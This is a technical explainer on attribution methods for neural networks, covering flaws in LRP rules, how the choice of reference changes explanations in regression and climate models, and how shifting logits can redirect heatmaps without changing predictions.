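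LRP programs apply the finished fractions without computing the root points, so nothing ensures that those points are in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they checked whether the gradient at the root point equalled the gradient at the input, as it must if both points are in the same region.

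None of the four rules tested (zero, gamma, w² and z⁺) passed for every input. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the root point was exactly the same as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

This result is enough to refute a general claim, but the network was untrained, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a root point to be valid, so the true share of valid root points could be even lower.

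Montavon and colleagues required biases of zero or less so that an all-zero input would always be a root point, but this restriction helps less than they had hoped. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), both the output and the gradient are zero at (0, 0), so an expansion from there would give both inputs an attribution of zero.

### Nearly the same map for every class

These objections concern the justification of the rules. Two years earlier, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) had reported that several rules also fail in practice, producing almost the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about. For one photograph, the z⁺ rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel."

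The cause is that z⁺ passes down only positive shares. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second passes 40% and 60%. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Explaining class A | Explaining class B |
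|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer averages the relevance and shrinks the difference between the classes to 30% of its previous size, so after five layers the relevance barely depends on which class is being explained.

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the sequence, a product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Choosing a different output to explain can then change only the overall size or sign of the map, and rescaling the map for display usually removes the difference in size. The relevances still add up to the chosen logit, so checking their sum does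 not reveal the problem.

Negative shares can prevent this. If one neuron passes shares of 2 and −1 and the other passes −1 and 2, each neuron's shares still sum to 1, but the difference between the classes triples at each layer instead of shrinking.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on a small image classifier and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored from about 0.4 to 0.8. They also replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and the same methods again produced similar maps.

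The affected methods included z⁺ and the common alpha-beta rule, which multiplies the positive shares by α = 2 and the negative shares by β = 1 before subtracting. Higher values of α and β weakened the convergence but made the maps noisy. The zero rule was not affected because it amounts to gradient×input in these networks. PatternAttribution was affected, although it was the only additive method in the digit experiments to withstand every shift of the encoding.

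Apart from the gradient-like zero rule, DeepLIFT was the only method with its own backward rules that did not converge. In the version that separates positive and negative contributions, a positive contribution becomes negative when it passes back through a negative weight, and a negative one becomes positive. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this prevented convergence by stopping contributions from changing sign, and the altered DeepLIFT converged like the others. They had changed only the rule for linear layers, so DeepLIFT's class sensitivity comes from that rule and not from its explicit reference.

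### Composite rules

LRP's developers had practical reasons for using positive shares. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) want an explanation to change gradually when the input does. They show that gradient-based explanations can fail this test even for max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers. Gradient×input gives (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1) but (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), so a tiny change in x₁ moves all the credit from one input to the other. When they build the same function from ReLU neurons, the z⁺ rule's result changes only slightly between these points, from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.505).

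The 2017 tutorial also warns that LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, and recommends networks with few such layers. This advice anticipates part of the later criticism, because relevance mixes fastest in fully connected layers.

A composite uses different rules in different layers. A common one applies the zero or epsilon rule to the fully connected layers at the top, where the classes separate, and z⁺ or the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below. The map stays smooth because of the positive shares in the lower layers, while the negative shares at the top preserve information about the class. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that the map from such a composite changes with the explained class.

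The improvement is limited to coarse detail. If the last convolutional layer divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, the upper layers can make each cell of the map brighter or darker. The pattern inside a cell is almost the same for every class and comes from the convolutional layers, where the relevance still converges. The composite did not remove the overall convergence in ResNet-50, where a layer that averages over the whole picture passes the same gradient vector back to all positions.

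To choose among composites, the 2017 tutorial suggests starting with the deep Taylor rules, moving to the alpha-beta rule if the map is too diffuse, and otherwise comparing rules by pixel-flipping. Pixel-flipping is the deletion test described earlier, so the choice of rule can depend on the value used to replace pixels.

### The dispute over the tests

Arras and colleagues defended z⁺ in 2022 with a benchmark of questions about objects in computer-generated scenes. They knew which object each question concerned, and found that z⁺ highlighted it particularly well. They suggested that convergence might be a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

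Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with 1,000 comparisons on a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. The map moved to other objects when they changed the question, but did not visibly change when they kept the question and explained a wrong answer instead of the right one. This network combines a summary of the question with the image features at an early stage, so the question can affect the map independently of the final layers.

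The two findings are compatible. The benchmark shows that z⁺ can locate the object a question is about, which may be all that some users need. Sixt and colleagues concede something similar for brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough and the image contains little contradictory evidence. But the map cannot explain why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere", because it would look the same if someone retrained the last layers to give the opposite answer.

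Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomization tests should not be used to rank attribution methods. A map of pure noise passes these tests easily because it resembles no other map. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. Even a correct explanation should therefore stay partly the same.

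This is a good reason not to prefer one method over another just because its maps change somewhat more after randomization. It is a weaker reply to the comparison between classes, which keeps every weight and changes only the output being explained. Two classes may share some evidence, but the cat and spaniel maps were almost indistinguishable. The matrix theorem does not depend on randomization either.

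Later work supports rules that keep negative shares but does not settle which rule is best. Sarpong and Commey report that composites were more faithful to the network in experiments than any single rule. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares rules on networks that process graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). The graphs were artificial, so the researchers knew which nodes determined the answer.

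| Rules | Highest-scoring node was a true one | Share of relevance on true nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon and gamma | 100% | About 93–98% |
| Alpha-beta and z⁺ | About 60–64% | About 55–67% |

The network made no errors on the tasks behind these figures, so its mistakes can't explain the differences between the rules. On a harder task with a sparse signal, where accuracy was about 80%, none of the rules worked well. The ranking contradicts the 2017 advice to start with z⁺ in the hidden layers, which was based mainly on image classifiers.

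Without settling these disputes, a user can check for the most serious failure by computing the map again for a different class. If the two maps look the same after rescaling, the rule does not explain what distinguishes the classes.

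## Prices and forecasts: choosing the value to compare with

The decision boundary is a natural value to compare a classifier's score with, since it separates "cat" from "not a cat". A regression model, which predicts a number such as a price or a temperature, has no such boundary. If a model values an item at $1,200, one user may ask why the value is not zero, and another why it is above the usual $1,000. The features that raise the prediction from $1,000 to $1,200 may differ from those that raise it from zero to $1,000.

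Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should choose the reference output as part of the question. This reverses the usual order, in which a DeepLIFT user picks a reference input and the reference output follows from it. When the user starts with an output value, the method has to find something in the inputs or the network that corresponds to it.

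Complete attributions are easier to interpret in regression than in classification. They have the same unit as the prediction, such as dollars or degrees, whereas a share of a classifier's logit has no everyday meaning.

### An auction with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues use the example of an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the model predicts the maximum, 1,100.

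A bidder's Shapley value is how much adding that bidder raises the price, averaged over the two possible orders of adding the bidders. A bidder not yet added counts as bidding 0. For example, if bidder 2 comes first, the price rises from 0 to 900, and bidder 1 then adds only 200.

Now suppose the seller will not accept less than a reserve price of 1,000. The seller wants to know who is responsible for the gain of 100, so the reference output is 1,000. The explained output becomes max(0, y − 1,000), where y is the price. Replacing negative values with 0 is called clipping.

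| Who comes first | Bidder 1 (reference output 0) | Bidder 2 (reference output 0) | Bidder 1 (reference output 1,000) | Bidder 2 (reference output 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 1,100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 200 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 650 | 450 | 100 | 0 |

Bidder 2 helped to raise the price above 0 but did nothing to raise it above 1,000.

Subtracting 1,000 without clipping would not have changed the Shapley values. They depend only on differences between outputs, so the constant cancels, and the bidders would still receive 650 and 450.

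Clipping works only if the reference output lies between 0 and the prediction, and Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that it can introduce some bias. Suppose a model values a property at 700 for the house plus 500 for the land, and the reference output is 1,000. Neither part exceeds 1,000 alone, so each adds nothing above that value if it is counted first and 200 if it is counted second. Averaging the two orders gives each part 100, although the house is worth more.

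The seller could instead use as the reference a pair of bids whose maximum is exactly 1,000, but there are many such pairs. With (1,000, 900), the Shapley values are 100 and 0. With (0, 1,000), they are 150 and −50, because bidder 2's actual bid is now below the reference bid. Averaging over many references makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but takes more computation.

Turning the problem into a classification of whether the price is above 1,000 discards how far the price is from 1,000. The functions P, P²/1,000 and 1,000 + tanh(P − 1,000) all cross 1,000 at P = 1,000, so they produce the same classifier, but at P = 1,100 they exceed 1,000 by 100, 210 and 1.

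### Why changing the last bias is not enough

LRP has no reference input to adjust. The obvious way to make it explain the gain is to lower the network's last bias by 1,000, so that the output is 100 instead of 1,100. Letzgus and colleagues write the maximum of two positive bids as a small network, which shows why this fails:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

a₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = ½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃

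For bids of 1,100 and 900, the three neurons have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0 and relevances of 1,000, 100 and 0. The first neuron represents the general level of the bids, and the other two represent the difference between them. Under the z⁺ rule, which passes down only positive shares, a₁ passes 550 to bidder 1 and 450 to bidder 2, and a₂ passes its 100 to bidder 1. The totals are 650 and 450, the same as the Shapley values for a reference output of 0.

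Lowering the last bias to −1,000 does not change the three activations or their weights. If LRP includes the bias in its denominators, it still assigns 1,000 to a₁ and 100 to a₂, and it assigns −1,000 to the bias. The bidders again get 650 and 450. If LRP leaves the bias out, it divides the new output of 100 between the neurons in the old proportions, and the bidders get about 59 and 41. Either way, bidder 2 gets 41% of the credit for a gain to which only bidder 1 contributed.

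A different last bias would not change DeepLIFT's attributions either. A DeepLIFT user can choose a reference with an output of 1,000, but must then make the same choice between pairs of bids with that output. In this network, the Rescale rule gives attributions of (100, 0) with the reference (1,000, 900) and about (183, −83) with the reference (0, 1,000).

### Retraining and restructuring

Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies for LRP. The first is to retrain a copy of the network to predict y − 1,000 directly, using only examples whose values fall in a chosen range. The last bias has to stay frozen, because training could otherwise lower it by 1,000 and leave the other parameters unchanged.

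Retraining works with any type of network, but it requires suitable training data and must be repeated for each reference output. The retrained copy may also reach similar predictions in a different way. It could pick up a misleading cue that the original did not use, or lose one that the original used and the explanation should have exposed.

The second remedy, restructuring, rewrites the last two layers without changing what the network computes, apart from subtracting the reference output. It requires a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer. It first turns the reference output ỹ into a set of reference activations ãⱼ:

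y − ỹ = Σⱼ (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼ + b, where Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ

Many sets of reference activations satisfy this condition. Letzgus and colleagues choose one by "flooding", which subtracts the same amount t from every activation, replaces negative results with 0, and adjusts t until the weighted sum equals the reference output. In the auction, t is 100:

| Neuron | Activation | Reference activation | Difference | Relevance before | Relevance after |
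|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (level of the bids) | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |
| a₂ (bidder 1's lead) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| a₃ (bidder 2's lead) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference activations satisfy the condition because half of 1,900 plus half of 100 is 1,000. Subtracting them removes most of the large activation, so the share of a₁ falls from 91% to 50%, and the difference between the bids has more influence on the explanation.

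Each neuron now returns ReLU(z) − ã instead of ReLU(z), and the usual LRP rules do not cover such shifted neurons. The second step therefore replaces each one with three ordinary ReLUs:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(ã − z)

The two sides are equal for every z, as three values show for ã = 1,900:

| z | ReLU(z) − ã | ReLU(z − ã) | ReLU(−z) | −ReLU(ã − z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
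| 1,500 | −400 | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| −200 | −1,900 | 0 | 200 | −2,100 |

The last hidden layer becomes three times as large, and LRP can then run as usual. With the z⁺ rule, the 50 from a₁ splits into 27.5 for bidder 1 and 22.5 for bidder 2, and the 50 from a₂ goes to bidder 1. The two active copies that replace a₃ cancel each other. Bidder 1 therefore gets 77.5 and bidder 2 gets 22.5. This is closer to the clipped Shapley values of 100 and 0 than the 59 and 41 from changing the bias.

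The improvement depends on the LRP rule. Under the zero rule with biases in the denominators, LRP equals gradient×input in a ReLU network. It gives (1,100, 0) both before and after restructuring, because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient. The improvement therefore relies on LRP's dependence on how a network is wired, a dependence that Sundararajan and colleagues criticize.

### Tests on five datasets

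To test both remedies, Letzgus and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on each of five datasets. Two were real, covering 442 diabetes patients and 506 housing values in Boston. The other three were artificial, including the auction with eight bidders instead of two. None had more than 13 features, so the team could compute clipped Shapley values and treat them as the correct answers.

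The tests also included two simple corrections to an ordinary LRP explanation. Shifting subtracts an equal share of the reference output from every feature, which would give (150, −50) in the two-bidder auction. Scaling multiplies all the attributions by the same factor, which would give (59, 41).

The table shows the errors for a reference output halfway between the output for an all-zero input and the highest output. Random attributions with the correct sum would have an error of 1.

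| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of eight numbers | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| Linear function | 0.341 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| Friedman (artificial, nonlinear) | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.124 |
| Diabetes | 0.344 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Boston housing | 0.382 | 0.332 | 0.266 |

Shifting was much worse than random, with an error of 4.9 on the maximum of eight numbers. The average error across all the datasets and three reference outputs was more than 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling, and 17% lower with retraining.

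Restructuring helped least, by about 15%, on the maximum of eight numbers, even though the auction example motivated it. In the hand-built network, one neuron represents the general level of the bids, so flooding can easily locate it and reduce its influence. A trained network may spread the same information over many neurons with small activations, which flooding removes as if they were fine detail. Letzgus and colleagues report that restructuring's advantage over scaling grew when they used only 20 neurons, which fits this explanation.

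The clipped Shapley values are also an imperfect standard. In the property example, a method that gave the house and the land equal credit would count as more accurate than one that gave the house more.

### Ages, wines and molecules

Letzgus and colleagues then restructured a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. It combined the image network VGG-16 with a new layer of 256 neurons, and they trained it on about 20,000 faces. They explained its predictions for people aged 1, 50 and 96, using reference outputs of 10, 40 and 80 years.

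For the 96-year-old, the whole face contributed to the difference from a reference output of 10 years, but the difference from 80 came mainly from the area around the eyes. The 50-year-old's face had no areas of strongly positive or negative relevance when the reference output was 40, which suggests that the network detected nothing unusual for that age group. For the baby, the eyes mattered most in the comparison with 10 years. The baby's hat and hairline received more relevance as the reference output rose, possibly because the network associated the hat with white hair.

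These findings come from looking at heatmaps, not from testing whether the highlighted areas affected the prediction. Letzgus and colleagues also used an LRP rule that keeps only positive shares in the convolutional layers. As with class scores, such a rule limits how much a heatmap's fine detail can change when the explained output changes.

In a later study, *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) did test a similar finding. They divide a model's output into slices and explain each slice separately. With slices of 500, a price of 1,100 becomes 500 + 500 + 100, and in the auction the third slice is the same as the clipped gain above the reserve price. For LRP, they train a replacement for the last part of the network, because otherwise all the slices depend on the same single output.

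They applied this method to people whose predicted age was above 77. In the slice above 77 years, the area around the mouth counted against a higher age, which did not appear in the ordinary explanation. They then replaced parts of each photograph with the same parts of a younger-looking average face. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, while replacing the mouth raised it for many people. This supports the explanation, although the average face is itself a choice of reference.

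*XpertAI* also includes a model that predicts the ratings of Spanish red wines. Price was the most important feature for distinguishing an excellent wine from a bad one, but features related to quality became much more important when the excellent wine was compared with other good wines.

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues tested retraining on a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. With a reference output of zero, individual atoms received much of the relevance, and it was hard to tell strong bonds from weak ones. After the researchers retrained the network with a reference output based on the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds, double bonds and aromatic rings stood out, as a chemist would expect.

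In another test, they stretched one carbon-oxygen bond. The retrained network's heatmap clearly changed around that bond, while the original's hardly changed. However, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained network 2.46. The heatmaps may therefore differ partly because the networks learned different things, not because of the reference output. Restructuring would have avoided this problem because it preserves the predictions.

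### One year's temperature and four references

In time series data, earlier or later periods can serve as references. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), a framework for explaining changes in business figures, recommends the previous month or year as a natural choice, and an average over many references when a single one is noisy.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show the effect of this choice in a climate prediction task in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They used 80 runs of a climate model, each simulating the years 1850 to 2100. Their network receives a 10,512-cell map of one year's temperatures from one run and predicts that year's global average temperature across all the runs. Averaging over the runs largely removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so the network has to distinguish the underlying warming from these fluctuations.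 On runs not used in training, its average error was about 0.07°C.

For the map of 2022 in one of these runs, the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, using four references:

| Reference | Reference output | Attributions sum to | Question | Most important regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every grid cell | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Why is the world at 15.4°C and not at 0°C? | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
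| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | What made 2022 warmer than the late 19th century? | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
| The year 2025 in the same run | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | The North Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

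The choice of reference changed which regions were important, as well as the size and sign of the attributions. The Himalayas were among the most important regions with the 1850–1880 reference but not with the zero reference. Much of the deep tropics was important only with the zero reference.

Mamalakis and colleagues conclude from the attributions with a zero reference that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the world above 0°C. These attributions are weak evidence for this, because with a zero reference each cell's attribution depends on its own temperature, and the tropics are warm. Attributions for a program that averaged all the cells would also highlight the tropics, though the program would have learned nothing about the climate.

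A large difference from the reference receives little attribution if the network does not respond to it. The polar regions warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, yet they received almost no attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of global warming. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but this pattern also received little attribution in the comparison with 2022.

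For each reference, the two attribution methods gave almost identical maps, probably because the task is nearly linear. Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 hidden layers instead of two and got very similar results. In this case, the reference affected the maps far more than the choice between these two methods or the depth of the network.

They consider a single reference containing no information enough for a classifier, because its classes already define the comparison. The DNA examples give reason to doubt this, since shuffled sequences and other binding sites served there as references for different questions.

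### A chaotic system seen from two places

The Lorenz-63 system, which Higgs and colleagues used to compare attribution methods, makes the effect of a reference easy to see because each state is a point with three coordinates, x, y and z. Over time, the points trace a butterfly shape with two lobes. The near future is fairly predictable on either lobe, but between them a tiny change can determine which lobe the system moves to next.

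Higgs and colleagues first used integrated gradients to explain their network's forecasts, with the average state as the reference. The importance scores were roughly symmetrical between the two lobes and low near the centre. Overall, y was the most important input.

Higgs and colleagues then kept the same network and method but moved the reference to an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe. Scores fell almost to zero for nearby states on the left lobe and grew towards the centre and the right lobe. The earlier scores show why a forecast differs from the forecast for an average state, and the new ones show why it differs from the forecast for the extreme state. They write, "Neither picture is wrong", and warn that an input may look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

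References close to the current state give another result. When Higgs and colleagues computed Shapley values using real states near each input, x and y became most important in the unstable region between the lobes. The plain gradient shows a similar pattern, which makes sense because both measure the effect of small changes. Nearby states are therefore suited to finding where the forecast is fragile, and the average state to finding what makes the current forecast unusual.

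As with the digits, the meaning of a zero reference depends on how the user has prepared the data. In the system's original coordinates, (0, 0, 0) is a state the system never visits once it has settled into its usual pattern. Higgs and colleagues standardized the inputs, so zero became the average state, which the system may not be able to reach either. For weather models, they suggest alternatives such as the average for that day of the year, another forecast, or another run of the same model.

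Two methods can use the same reference and still score inputs differently. After standardization, gradient×input and integrated gradients both compared each state with the average. But when Higgs and colleagues grouped the methods by how closely their scores correlated, gradient×input fell into one group with the LRP rules, and integrated gradients into another with exact Shapley values. Higgs and colleagues describe the groups' scores as answers to different questions. Since the reference was the same, though, the difference between gradient×input and integrated gradients must come from the calculation, because gradient×input uses only the slope at the current state.

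The choice of LRP rule also mattered. Scores from the epsilon and gamma rules correlated with gradient×input at 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.68 when one layer used a rule that keeps only positive shares. Higgs and colleagues advise against such rules for predictions that can go up or down, because the rules discard evidence for a lower value. A forecast often depends on opposing influences, such as heating and cooling, and an explanation that omits one cannot show how they balance.

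## Class scores or probabilities: changing the explanation without changing the prediction

A classifier has two outputs to explain for each class, a logit and a probability, whereas a regression model has one for each quantity it predicts. The choice between logits and probabilities matters even though both rank the classes in the same order, because many different sets of logits produce the same probabilities. Someone can therefore change a network's logits, and the explanations of those logits, without changing any prediction.

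### Why DeepLIFT explains logits

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits because a probability cannot rise above 1, however strong the evidence is. Their example is a network with a single sigmoid output, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y), whose logit is y = x₁ + x₂. With a reference of (0, 0), the reference output is σ(0) = 0.5, so the attributions for the probability cannot sum to more than 0.5.

| Input | Logit | Probability | Attribution for the logit | Attribution for the probability |
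|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | Almost 1 | (50, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (100, 100) | 200 | Almost 1 | (100, 100) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Between the first row and the second, the contribution of x₁ to the logit doubles, but its credit for the probability halves. (The paper misprints the probability in the second row as close to 0.)

This affects comparisons between inputs, such as a search for high-scoring motifs across thousands of DNA sequences. It does not affect the ranking of features within one input, because the Rescale rule multiplies all the logit's attributions by the same factor. The factor is 0.5/50 = 0.01 in the first row and 0.5/200 = 0.0025 in the second.

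Explaining logits is still common. For example, *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) applies DeepLIFT to the score before softmax to find the image features that support a class.

### A shift that softmax cancels

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same quantity t to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by e^t, which cancels:

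e^(z_A + t) / Σₖ e^(zₖ + t) = e^(z_A) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Logits of 12 and 10, for example, give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. The quantity t can be any function of the input, such as the brightness of one corner of a picture, as long as it is the same for every class.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding t to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of t, which can be anything, while the probabilities and their gradients stay the same. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

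The problem also affects integrated gradients. They give two networks the same attributions if the explained output is the same for every input, but two networks can produce the same probabilities for every input and still have different logits.

With a single sigmoid output, each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, so the logit cannot shift without changing the prediction. The shift therefore does not affect the yes-or-no DNA tasks that Shrikumar and colleagues used.

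If logits can contain an arbitrary extra term, it is puzzling that their gradients usually highlight sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an answer. A logit can be read as the logarithm of how common a picture is together with its class label, up to a constant. It then splits into two parts:

z_A = log p(A | x) + log p(x) + constant

The first part is the log-probability of class A given the picture x. The second part measures how typical the picture is, and it plays the role of t because it is the same for every class. On this reading, an explanation of a logit mixes the reasons for choosing the class with the reasons why the picture looks typical.

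Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network so that its implied picture of the data became more accurate and another so that it became less accurate. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how well the networks still classified the pictures. Gradients from the first network identified unimportant pixels better than those of an ordinary network, and gradients from the second did worse. The first network's gradients also explained the ordinary network better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. However, the extra training lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The experiment supports the view that sensible logit gradients are a by-product of training and that the classification task does not guarantee them.

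The same reasoning applies to deletion tests. A drop in a logit after deleting pixels may come entirely from the shared part, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### A heatmap drawn to one corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, deliberately used the shift to produce a misleading explanation. They altered VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its last pooling layer represents a picture as a coarse grid with many activations at each position. They summed all the activations at the top left position, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network returns the same probabilities as the original for every picture.

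They explained both networks with Grad-CAM, which combines the activations of a late layer with the gradients of the explained output to make a coarse heatmap. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's heatmap covered the ball, but the altered network's covered the upper left corner. It covered the same corner when they explained the class "maze" instead, and when they used a picture of a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities were the same for both networks.

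The demonstration consists of a few pictures, and it is unclear which version of Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The standard formula averages each channel's gradient over all positions, so t would add to the heatmap wherever the layer is active, not only in the corner. The published heatmaps probably come from a variant that keeps the positions separate, but t changes the heatmap with either version.

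The alteration needs no change to the pictures. It also needs no retraining, unlike attacks that fine-tune a network until its explanations mislead. Further training would not remove it, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to t is therefore zero. Anyone who can replace a model in a public repository could make this change, and users who check only the predictions would not notice.

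Lerma and Lucas say that much of their argument extends to LRP and DeepLIFT, but they did not test either. For DeepLIFT, the extension follows from the Linear rule. The new logit is the weighted sum z_A + t, in which t has a weight of 1, so the multipliers add up:

m(xᵢ→z_A + t) = m(xᵢ→z_A) + m(xᵢ→t)

When we multiply by each pixel's distance from the reference, its new attribution is its old attribution plus its attribution for t. With Lerma and Lucas's t, only the attributions of pixels that feed into the top left grid position change. The reference limits the change somewhat, because the added attributions sum to t(x) − t(x′). If t is the same constant for every input, the added attributions are all zero.

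For LRP with the zero rule and biases in the denominators, t receives relevance equal to its own value and passes it down to the same corner. The rest of the relevance stays where it was. Under the z⁺ rule, t receives the fraction t/(P + t) of the relevance, where P is the sum of the other positive contributions, so a large enough t receives almost all of it.

### Subtracting the class average

The DeepLIFT paper already contains a remedy, although its stated purpose is different. Softmax compares each class with all the others, and an explanation of a single logit leaves that comparison out. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting each feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

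C′ᵢ,A = Cᵢ,A − (1/n) Σₖ Cᵢ,ₖ

where Cᵢ,A is the contribution of feature i to the logit of class A. If t adds the same amount to a feature's contribution for every class, it adds that amount to the mean as well, and the subtraction removes it.

Suppose that x₁ contributes 3 to class A and 1 to class B, while x₂ contributes 1 to each. Now add 10 to both of x₂'s contributions:

| | x₁ to A | x₁ to B | x₂ to A | x₂ to B | Corrected values for A (x₁, x₂) |
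|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| After the shift | 3 | 1 | 11 | 11 | (1, 0) |

The raw contributions to A rank x₁ above x₂ in the original network and below it after the shift. The corrected values are the same in both networks, and the value for x₂ is zero, which is right because x₂ does not help distinguish the classes.

The cancellation is exact for DeepLIFT because the Linear rule handles the last step, which adds t to the logits. Below that step, the multipliers depend only on the activations for the input and the reference, not on the class being explained. The cancellation therefore holds whether the hidden layers use Rescale or RevealCancel.

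In LRP, whether the cancellation holds depends on the rule for the layer that computes the logits. The zero rule preserves it if the denominators include the biases, since each input then receives exactly its contribution xᵢwᵢ. Other rules compute shares that are nonlinear in the weights, so t no longer adds the same amount to each class's attributions. The next table shows the corrected values for A when both inputs equal 1 and there are no biases. Here x₁ contributes 3 to A and 1 to B, and x₂ contributes −1 to A and 0 to B. The shift again adds 10 to both of x₂'s contributions.

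| Rule in the last layer | Corrected values before the shift | Corrected values after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.7, −0.2) | (1, −0.5) |
| z⁺ | (0.5, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| w² | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.55, −0.05) |

Only the zero rule gives the same attributions both times, and only if its denominators include any nonzero biases. The alpha-beta rule fails, as z⁺ does, because it treats positive and negative contributions separately. The epsilon rule gives approximately the same attributions, with an error that grows with ε.

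A composite that uses the zero rule in the last layer and the z⁺ rule in the layers below still cancels t, because the lower layers divide relevance in the same proportions for every class. But subtracting the mean cannot undo the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found, because once every class's heatmap is a multiple of the same pattern, so is the difference between any two heatmaps.

### Shifts that nobody intended

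Two recent studies tested the effect on LRP. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained new classification layers on top of image networks, keeping the other weights fixed. To show the role of the shift, they added the same vector to the weights of every class, which changes all the logits equally. They arranged pictures from different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive relevance for one class fell on that class's picture. One version of the layer scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%, although the two always make the same predictions.

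They propose training the layer differently. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for softmax classifiers, ignores any quantity added to all the logits. Binary cross-entropy gives each class its own sigmoid, so raising the logits of wrong classes costs something. The network's other layers stayed the same, but the LRP scores on the grid test rose for each of these four ways of pretraining them:

| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
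|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

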